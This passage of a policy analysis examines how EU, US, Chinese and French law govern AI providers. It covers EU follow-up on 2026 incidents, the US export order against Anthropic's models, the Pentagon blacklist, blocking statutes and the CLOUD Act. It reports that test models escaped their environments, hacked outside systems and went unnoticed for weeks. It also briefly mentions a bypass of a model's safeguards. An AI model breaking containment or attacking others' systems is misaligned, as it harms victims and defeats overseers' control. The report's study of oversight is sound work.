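Regulators can also learn of attacks from the victims. Under the GDPR, an organisation that loses personal data in an attack must normally tell its data protection authority within 72 hours, wherever the attacker is. This helps when the victim is in Europe, but the victim may not know which company's model attacked it, as was the case for Hugging Face.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no official report on the "RubyGems" incident, named after a repository of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a provider must report it. OpenAI may have thought this one fell below the threshold, or that the Act didn't cover it. The AI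 Office can disagree with such a judgement only if it learns of the incident some other way.

### What the Commission did

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies around the world (MLex, 2026). They also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This round was a general check on the industry, and the incidents were only part of the background.

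OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The German news agency report dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) made the Commission's demand public on 9 October. That day Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the questions about security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, she said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

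She made those earlier remarks to the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and whether humans can still monitor new models.

The panel gives advice, but a simple majority of its members can also issue an alert that allows the AI Office to request information, evaluate a model or ask for changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission has not announced an alert about these incidents, and it has little need of one for OpenAI and Anthropic because the office has already used its power to request information. An alert would be more useful against a provider that had reported nothing. The office has also opened a complaint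 tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what each company had changed in response, according to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies' earlier disclosures had apparently not settled even the number of incidents.

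At least one European organisation seems to have been a target. In early September, MLex reported a new incident involving OpenAI's models, this time aimed at a German website. An open letter from three civil society groups, which Uuk also summarises, refers more broadly to attacks on European computer systems. The victims' location could matter legally. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no territorial limit, but Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so a company might argue that an attack with only American victims is outside the EU's remit. However, a model that can break into an American company's systems can presumably break into a French one's.

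In early December, about four and a half months after OpenAI's public disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported at the time that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc. The process has been slow, but both companies have replied, whereas Clearview did not reply to European data protection authorities.

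Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, therefore went too far when he told MLex that the AI Office's strongest power is to impose fines and that it can't keep a model off the European market. But he has a point about these incidents, since withdrawing a model achieves nothing if the provider has never released it.

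### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) of the Act is the companies' best defence. It exempts research, testing and development of AI models before a company places them on the market. The defence runs roughly as follows:

1. The models involved were not yet on the market.
2. They got out during testing.
3. The Act doesn't apply to testing before a model is on the market, so the companies had no duty to report.

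Küsters, writing for the German think tank cep, largely accepts this in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and thinks the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. But Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules are perfectly adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Accounts conflict on whether the models were off the market. OpenAI described its models as unreleased, according to MLex. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, says that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released and available in Europe. If it was on the market when the test took place, the exemption can't cover it. The unsigned article about Anthropic names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, so the answer could differ between incidents.

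The Commission could also argue that some unreleased models count as being on the market, because its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. An unreleased version of a model that Europeans can already buy might therefore qualify, but a model from a new training run would not.

It is also unclear whether the companies were still "testing" in the sense of Article 2(8) once their models had reached other people's computers. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that escapes. That may be good policy, but the text supports it only weakly. An accident doesn't fit the Act's definition of real-world testing well, because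 the Act defines it as something a company does on purpose to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory.

The Commission also argues that using a model internally might itself count as placing it on the market, and it told MLex that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, give this argument some support. Under them, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If an escaped model took personal data, the company would struggle to argue that nobody's rights were affected. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that assessing each case separately doesn't give companies enough legal certainty, and that the Act needs updating if the exemption does cover these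 incidents.

The strongest case against OpenAI and Anthropic probably concerns the other models they sell in Europe, whatever the status of the escaped ones. Those other models carry systemic risk, so Article 55 requires the companies to assess and reduce the risks from their development, sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company tests its models in an environment they can escape from, and doesn't notice the escape for weeks, its assessment of the models it already sells was probably inadequate too.

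The companies can reasonably answer that Article 55 attaches the duty to particular models, and that a failure in testing one doesn't prove the provider assessed another badly. This answer is weaker the more the tests had in common, such as the same isolated environment, monitoring tools and staff. The Commission has asked about these, and the companies know much more about them than it does.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, it may not get earlier reports. Failing to assess risks and failing to report an incident are separate breaches, so the Commission could fine a company for a poor risk assessment and still lose on whether the company owed it a report within five days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is on the Scientific Panel, though its members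 serve in a personal capacity.

The companies could also base a defence on the timing of the incidents. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Hugging Face attack came a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish it for what it did before then. That argument would be harder to make about its answers to the Commission's later requests.

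### Would a European company have had the same defence?

If Mistral had tested an unreleased model in Paris, and the model had escaped and hacked a German website, Mistral could rely on Article 2(8) in the same way. The code's five-day deadline would apply to it as a signatory, and the same lawyers would disagree about whether it had to report. This uncertainty comes from the scope of the law, so a European buyer would not avoid it by choosing Mistral over OpenAI.

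The provider's nationality would matter afterwards, if the authorities didn't believe the company. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in France, and the exemption in the AI Act doesn't displace other laws. French investigators could search Mistral's offices for test logs, as they searched X's, and question its engineers. To investigate OpenAI or Anthropic, they would mostly need American help, unless the company had run its tests in Paris.

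Staff who report their employer also have better protection in Europe. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts reports from anywhere. But if a Californian employer dismissed someone for using it, European law would be of little practical help. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but has no provision for reports to foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco therefore has good reason to report to an American authority.

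Article 55 would require a Chinese provider to send the AI Office the same report, but without fixed deadlines, because no Chinese provider has signed the code of practice. The Chinese government would probably get a report much sooner. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Chinese rules from 2021 also forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed software flaw from sharing it with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese model broke into a European company through such a flaw, the developer might not be allowed to tell the AI Office how. American law has no comparable general ban. This difference is probably the clearest effect of nationality on incident reporting, but it's untested, because no Chinese or European provider is known to have had an incident like these.

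A provider that releases open weights may never know there is an incident to report. If a criminal downloads a DeepSeek or Mistral model and uses it to attack a hospital, the company has no logs of what the model did. Like the AI Office, it would have to learn about the attack from the hospital, the police or the press.

According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are often international and likely to happen again, and that the EU is raising the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The AI Office currently depends mostly on what providers tell it, because no American agency has a general duty to pass on the incident reports it receives.

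## What can the home government do that no other government can?

A foreign regulator mostly has to ask an AI provider for what it wants, and its strongest threat is to close its own market. The provider's home government can order the company to stop serving customers in other countries. In June 2026 the US government did this to Anthropic with a private letter, and two of the company's models went offline worldwide within hours.

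### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved partners. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

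On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, according to an Anthropic source, the government phoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

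That deadline passed with the models still running. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, and by about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The order also held up the access Anthropic had offered ENISA.

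Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official gave a more practical reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems.

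Anthropic thought the danger was small. The researchers had asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which is routine defensive work. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, read Amazon's report after Anthropic chose to give it to her, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

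David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, disputed this account, saying that the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's account of the flaw seems more credible, because others can repeat most of its comparison and the government has published nothing to support Sacks's claims. But officials had about a day to decide, and they could reasonably have worried that a method that worked on one task would work on more dangerous ones.

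### Is using a model an export?

The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually does this through published rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement starts immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

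Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Applications for ordinary licences also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Lutnick's letter cited. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm could find no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, as the department did for Fable.

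The harder legal question is whether anything left the country. Someone who uses Fable from Toronto sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

The department also regulates "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, this counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model is not a release, because the user never sees the technology behind it. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

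The government's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival lab puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The essay's counterargument is that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough work, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

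Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the strength of the government's case depends on what it is controlling. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. Some answers, such as instructions for building an attack tool, might count as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. Use of the model in general is the broadest target and the hardest to fit into the law. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department did not yet have that power.

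In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the public notice and interagency process that the emerging technology provision requires, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard.

No court has answered these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the order ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, so another challenger would have to argue that the department had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

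The objections to the order look strong, but they didn't help Anthropic much in June. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the company's managers and offices are in the United States. Anthropic complied the same evening and then negotiated.

### What Anthropic conceded

On 26 June Lutnick eased the order by allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

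Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also made several commitments to the government:

- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt warning of serious methods for bypassing safeguards, and of patterns of misuse
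- its reports on threats before it publishes them
- staff and computing power for joint research and government testing

Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government. But the list is close to what the AI Office would want from Anthropic and has to obtain under its formal powers. The American government got it in 18 days, without a statute giving it a right to test models.

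The order also affected companies that had not received one themselves. In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary testing scheme. Someone familiar with the episode described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". That description seems fair, though there is no published standard for when a company needs permission.

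Congress may write a statute governing this power. In July a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute, so it objects more to how the government used this power than to the power itself.

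Other home governments have comparable powers but have not used them like this on a model. China restricts the export of certain algorithms and undid the sale of Manus. EU law lets member states require a licence, on public security grounds, for exporting unlisted goods, software or technology with military uses. France could therefore try to restrict Mistral, but it would face the same question about remote access.

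Beijing could order DeepSeek to stop publishing weights, but companies that already run its models would keep them. A European customer of Fable, by contrast, lost access to its model on the night of the order. Any claims for the losses would depend on contracts and the courts.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

In the months before the June order, the American government also tried to shut Anthropic out of the American market. This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

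American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

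On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier over the danger of sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

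Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

The Pentagon had applied the label under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling,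 the government had conceded that Anthropic had no hidden access to models it had delivered and that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only the argument that it could not trust the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation of Anthropic, reasoning that the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war outweighed the limited financial harm to one company. On 25 September it upheld the designation, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the definition. In October Anthropic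 asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The statute in the San Francisco case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, a term that is awkward to apply to an American company arguing with the government about contract terms. The statute in the Washington case covers sabotage by "any person". This difference may partly explain why the courts disagreed, although the judges also differed on how far to trust the government about security.

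Being American didn't protect Anthropic from its own government, and it made the company easier to coerce. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from Mistral, but it would struggle to force a company in Paris to supply a model. American nationality did help Anthropic in court. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Mistral's French parent could not have made the argument that won in San Francisco. A Chinese company has even less recourse, because China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final.

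### Blocking rules in China and France

A home government can also make it harder for its companies to answer foreign regulators. China and France have laws that do this, and both apply mainly based on location rather than nationality.

China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its licence. A separate law has a similar rule for personal data. Both laws apply to an American company with a data centre in Shanghai.

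The Chinese government argues that a foreign authority has no right to collect evidence on Chinese territory and should ask through official channels, under a treaty if there is one. Most countries take this view of police searches, and China also applies it to files. But official channels are slow, and the Chinese authorities can refuse without explaining why. If a European regulator asked Beijing for DeepSeek's training records, the request would probably take longer than the model's useful life.

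DeepSeek has nevertheless answered regulators in Korea and Italy. It isn't publicly known whether the company asked for approval first. The law may not cover requests from privacy and consumer authorities, or Chinese officials may have had no objection to answers about privacy policies and on-screen warnings. A request for training data or internal safety results would be a better test of the law.

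France passed its blocking statute in 1968 and strengthened it in 1980. It forbids giving foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information that could harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also forbids collecting documents in France as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through a treaty. It covers the staff of any company with its seat or an establishment in France, so it applies to OpenAI's Paris office as well as to Mistral. The maximum penalty is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

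French governments have defended the law as protection against American courts, which let the parties to a lawsuit demand far more documents than French courts do. In a 2019 report for the prime minister, the member of parliament Raphaël Gauvain argued that American authorities were using their laws against foreign companies partly for economic ends and that French companies had too little protection.

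France's blocking statute has rarely stopped companies from giving documents to foreign courts. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that it didn't prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce documents. Judges could see that France hardly enforced it. In the only well-known conviction, a lawyer was fined €10,000, and France's highest court upheld the fine in 2007. Since 2022 a company that receives a foreign demand must report it to an office in the economy ministry. Within a month the office gives an official opinion, which the company can show to a foreign judge.

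If an American agency asked Mistral for its test results, Mistral would have to notify that office and could use the French law as a reason to delay. The law wouldn't hinder the AI Office, because EU law takes precedence over French law. For a European regulator, this is an advantage of a European provider.

### American pressure on foreign regulators

The United States has no general law that stops companies from answering foreign regulators. Its recent measures are mostly aimed at the regulators themselves.

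In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. In August Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, warning that they might break American consumer law if they weakened Americans' privacy or censored Americans to comply with European or British rules. The letter comes closest to the Chinese and French approach, because it puts companies at risk for obeying a foreign regulator.

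In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral among the possible targets. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had championed the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2026 the press reported that the State Department had sent a cable telling American diplomats to oppose foreign laws on data sovereignty.

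The administration argues that European fines fall mostly on American companies and work like a tax on them, and that speech rules written in Brussels or London limit what Americans can say. The argument about speech has some force, since a global platform may well apply the strictest country's rules everywhere. The claim that the fines discriminate against American companies is weaker. The AI and privacy laws impose the same duties on everyone, and American companies pay many of the fines partly because they hold much of the market. The largest European privacy fine of 2025, €530 million, went to the Chinese-owned TikTok.

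It is hard to say how much the pressure has achieved. The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but dozens of European companies, including Mistral, had asked for a delay a year earlier. The AI Office still sent its requests for information in August, and the Commission is still considering formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The pressure may have had more effect on decisions that outsiders can't see, such as not opening a case or keeping a fine low.

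A Chinese or French provider can tell a foreign regulator that its home law forbids it to answer. An American provider usually can't, so a European regulator willing to ignore threats from Washington can still expect it to answer. The exception is access to the models themselves, as the June order showed.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American markets, wherever those firms are. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers and judge the quality of the audits. Dozens of countries allow these inspections.

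China refused inspections for well over a decade, arguing that working papers could contain state secrets and that foreign officials had no right to inspect on its territory. Its 2009 rules required audit papers to stay in China. In 2013 the two sides agreed on a way to share documents for individual investigations, but the board complained that it got little from the agreement and still could not inspect.

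The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, also tried to punish the auditors. In 2014 one of its judges ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. The ban never took effect. In 2015 the firms settled for $500,000 each and agreed to follow a procedure for handing over documents. A ban would have left many Chinese companies without an auditor, which may have made the regulator reluctant to impose one.

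In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, a company's shares would have to leave American markets if a foreign government prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. A year later the board formally found that China and Hong Kong were obstructing its inspections, which put more than 200 companies, together worth around a trillion dollars, at risk of removal.

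China relented in August 2022 and agreed to let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview staff. Chinese officials stressed that the papers would come through them and that they would take part in the interviews. The inspections took place in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland.

In autumn 2022, more than 30 staff from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. They later reported serious deficiencies in seven. That December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction, and Congress shortened the deadline for resolving any future dispute from three years to two. Inspectors have since returned, and the board doesn't appear to have made a new finding of obstruction.

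China did not let the inspectors see everything. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their files were probably among the most sensitive, and leaving meant the board could not inspect their future audits.

### Why the threat worked

The 2020 law succeeded where fines and bans had failed, mainly because it threatened Chinese companies' access to American investors, which the Chinese government wanted to keep. A ban on an accounting firm hurt the firm, but delisting would have cut off a large group of Chinese companies, and only Beijing could prevent it. The law also set a timetable, so both governments could see when the threat would take effect, and an American official could not quietly drop it in exchange for something else.

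AI regulators have nothing quite like this. The EU comes closest, since the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and American providers earn a lot in Europe. But the Commission would have to act against one company at a time, after an investigation, and could back down under pressure. The American government could also retaliate with tariffs, whereas China had few good ways to retaliate over listings. To copy the 2020 law, the EU would have to pass a law that bars a provider from the European market if its home government blocks evaluation access for a fixed period.

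Such a law would be much weaker against Chinese providers, which have little European revenue to lose. They also don't depend on foreign stock exchanges as Luckin did, since the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Advanced chips may offer the closest equivalent to the leverage of a New York listing, because Chinese developers want them badly and the American government controls many of the exports. But the United States holds that leverage, and has so far used chip controls to slow Chinese developers, not to gain access for inspectors.

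Britain has even less leverage over AI companies. AISI's access depends on companies wanting its help, and an American order like the one in June could end that access overnight.

Timing is another problem. Audit practices change slowly, so an inspector who waits three years can still learn whether a firm does good work. ENISA waited five months for Mythos, and Anthropic had released a newer version by the time the agency got access. A suitable deadline for AI would be a matter of weeks, which leaves little time for two governments to reach an agreement like the one in 2022. The inspection site would be the easiest part of that precedent to copy. A provider could let foreign testers use a model in a secure room in a third country without giving up control of the weights or test logs.

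## Whose authorities can demand the data customers give to a model?

When a customer sends a prompt to a hosted model, the text passes through computers owned by the provider or its cloud company, and a copy often stays there for weeks. A government can order one of those companies to hand over the text. The provider's home government is usually well placed to do this, but other governments usually are too.

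The American CLOUD Act of 2018, the law European buyers worry about most, often applies to European providers too, although many buyers assume it doesn't. Whether it applies depends on whether American courts have jurisdiction over the company, as they do over many European ones.

### How the CLOUD Act came about

In December 2013, American investigators in a drug case served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin and refused to hand over. The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that governs when providers may or must disclose customers' data. According to *Unpacking the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2018), both sides agreed that such warrants have no force abroad, but they disagreed about where the search would happen. Microsoft argued that it would happen in Ireland, where the servers were. The government argued that it would happen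 in the United States, because Microsoft could retrieve and disclose the emails from there.

A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, but several other federal courts sided with the government in similar cases. The appeals ruling had awkward results because some companies split a single account's data across several countries and keep moving it. In 2017 Google could not tell where all its data was at a given moment. The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in early 2018, but Congress ended it a month later by passing the CLOUD Act. A provider must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

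The Act covers electronic communication services, such as email, and services that store or process data for the public, such as cloud computing. It doesn't define "possession, custody, or control". American courts have applied the phrase for decades in other disputes, and the outcome depends heavily on the facts. Some judges ask whether the company has a legal right to the data, while others ask whether it can obtain it in practice. The phrase has little to do with the GDPR's "controller", which means whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

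Swire and Daskal, two American law professors who wrote answers to European questions about the Act, disagree with critics who called it a grab for power over foreign data. They seem right that the Act restored an old practice, though that is little comfort to European customers who never knew about it. Providers routinely complied with American orders for data abroad until Microsoft objected, and the professors think the government would probably have won in the Supreme Court.

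### What investigators need and what they get

Investigators can get a customer's name and contact details with a subpoena. They need a court order based on specific facts to get logs that show when and with whom someone communicated, and a warrant to get content. To issue a warrant, a judge has to find probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it, and the warrant has to describe the data. The law as written still lets investigators get some older messages with a subpoena or a weaker court order, but after an appeals ruling in 2010 the Justice Department adopted a policy of getting a warrant for all such content.

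These rules apply only to criminal investigations. The CLOUD Act did not change the laws on intelligence gathering or civil lawsuits, and it does not give anyone a right to audit a model. Investigators can use a warrant under the Act to get a customer's conversations, but not the model's weights, training data or safety test results, because those are the provider's own records. An American agency would need another legal power or the provider's consent to get them.

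The Stored Communications Act also forbids American providers to give the content of communications to foreign authorities, even if the suspect, the victim and the crime are all in the foreign country. This is an exception, since the United States generally lets companies answer foreign officials. The foreign police must instead ask the American government for help under a treaty, and Daskal cites a 2013 report that put the average wait at ten months.

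The CLOUD Act also lets the United States sign agreements that remove this obstacle for trusted partners. The partner's police can then send orders straight to American providers, as long as each order concerns a serious crime, identifies a specific person or account, and is open to review by a judge or other independent authority. They can't use these orders to target Americans or people in the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022, and Australia has one too. The EU started talks in 2019 but had no agreement as of early 2026.

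Because of a treaty between Britain and the United States, a British detective can ask an American AI company directly for a British suspect's chats, while a German detective has needed help from another government.

### Do prompts and answers count as content?

Congress did not write the Stored Communications Act with chatbots in mind. If the Act does not cover prompts, investigators might be able to get them with only a subpoena, and the ban on giving content to foreign police might not apply.

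Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that this law clearly covers both prompts and answers. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though one end is a computer. They have also treated search queries and text typed into web forms as content. Pfefferkorn cites two surveillance lawyers who reach the same conclusion about prompts from the law's legislative history. The argument seems strong, since a prompt differs little from a long search query.

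The American government appears to agree. In October 2025 journalists discovered the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, which Pfefferkorn (2025) describes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. Investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child abuse material, so they asked OpenAI to identify the account that had entered a particular prompt and received a particular answer. Their application cited the Stored Communications Act, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template for email accounts. The FBI has since used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

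In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026). The man had argued that the search would include privileged material from his defence, but the judge declined to rule on that.

It is less clear whether the American constitution protects chats as well. The government has long argued that people give up their privacy in anything they share with a company. Suarez and Mieczkowski think *Chatrie v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2026, undercuts this argument, although the decision never mentions AI. Before that ruling, Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* described the question as open. The answer probably matters little for European users, because the Supreme Court has held that the constitutional protection against searches doesn't cover the property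 of foreigners abroad. They depend on the statute, which requires a warrant regardless of the customer's nationality.

Government requests for OpenAI's user data are growing quickly but are still few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Between the two periods, requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. These figures don't include intelligence demands.

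### American jurisdiction, not American nationality

An American court can make a company, American or foreign, hand over data under the Act only if the court has jurisdiction over the company and the company has control of the data.

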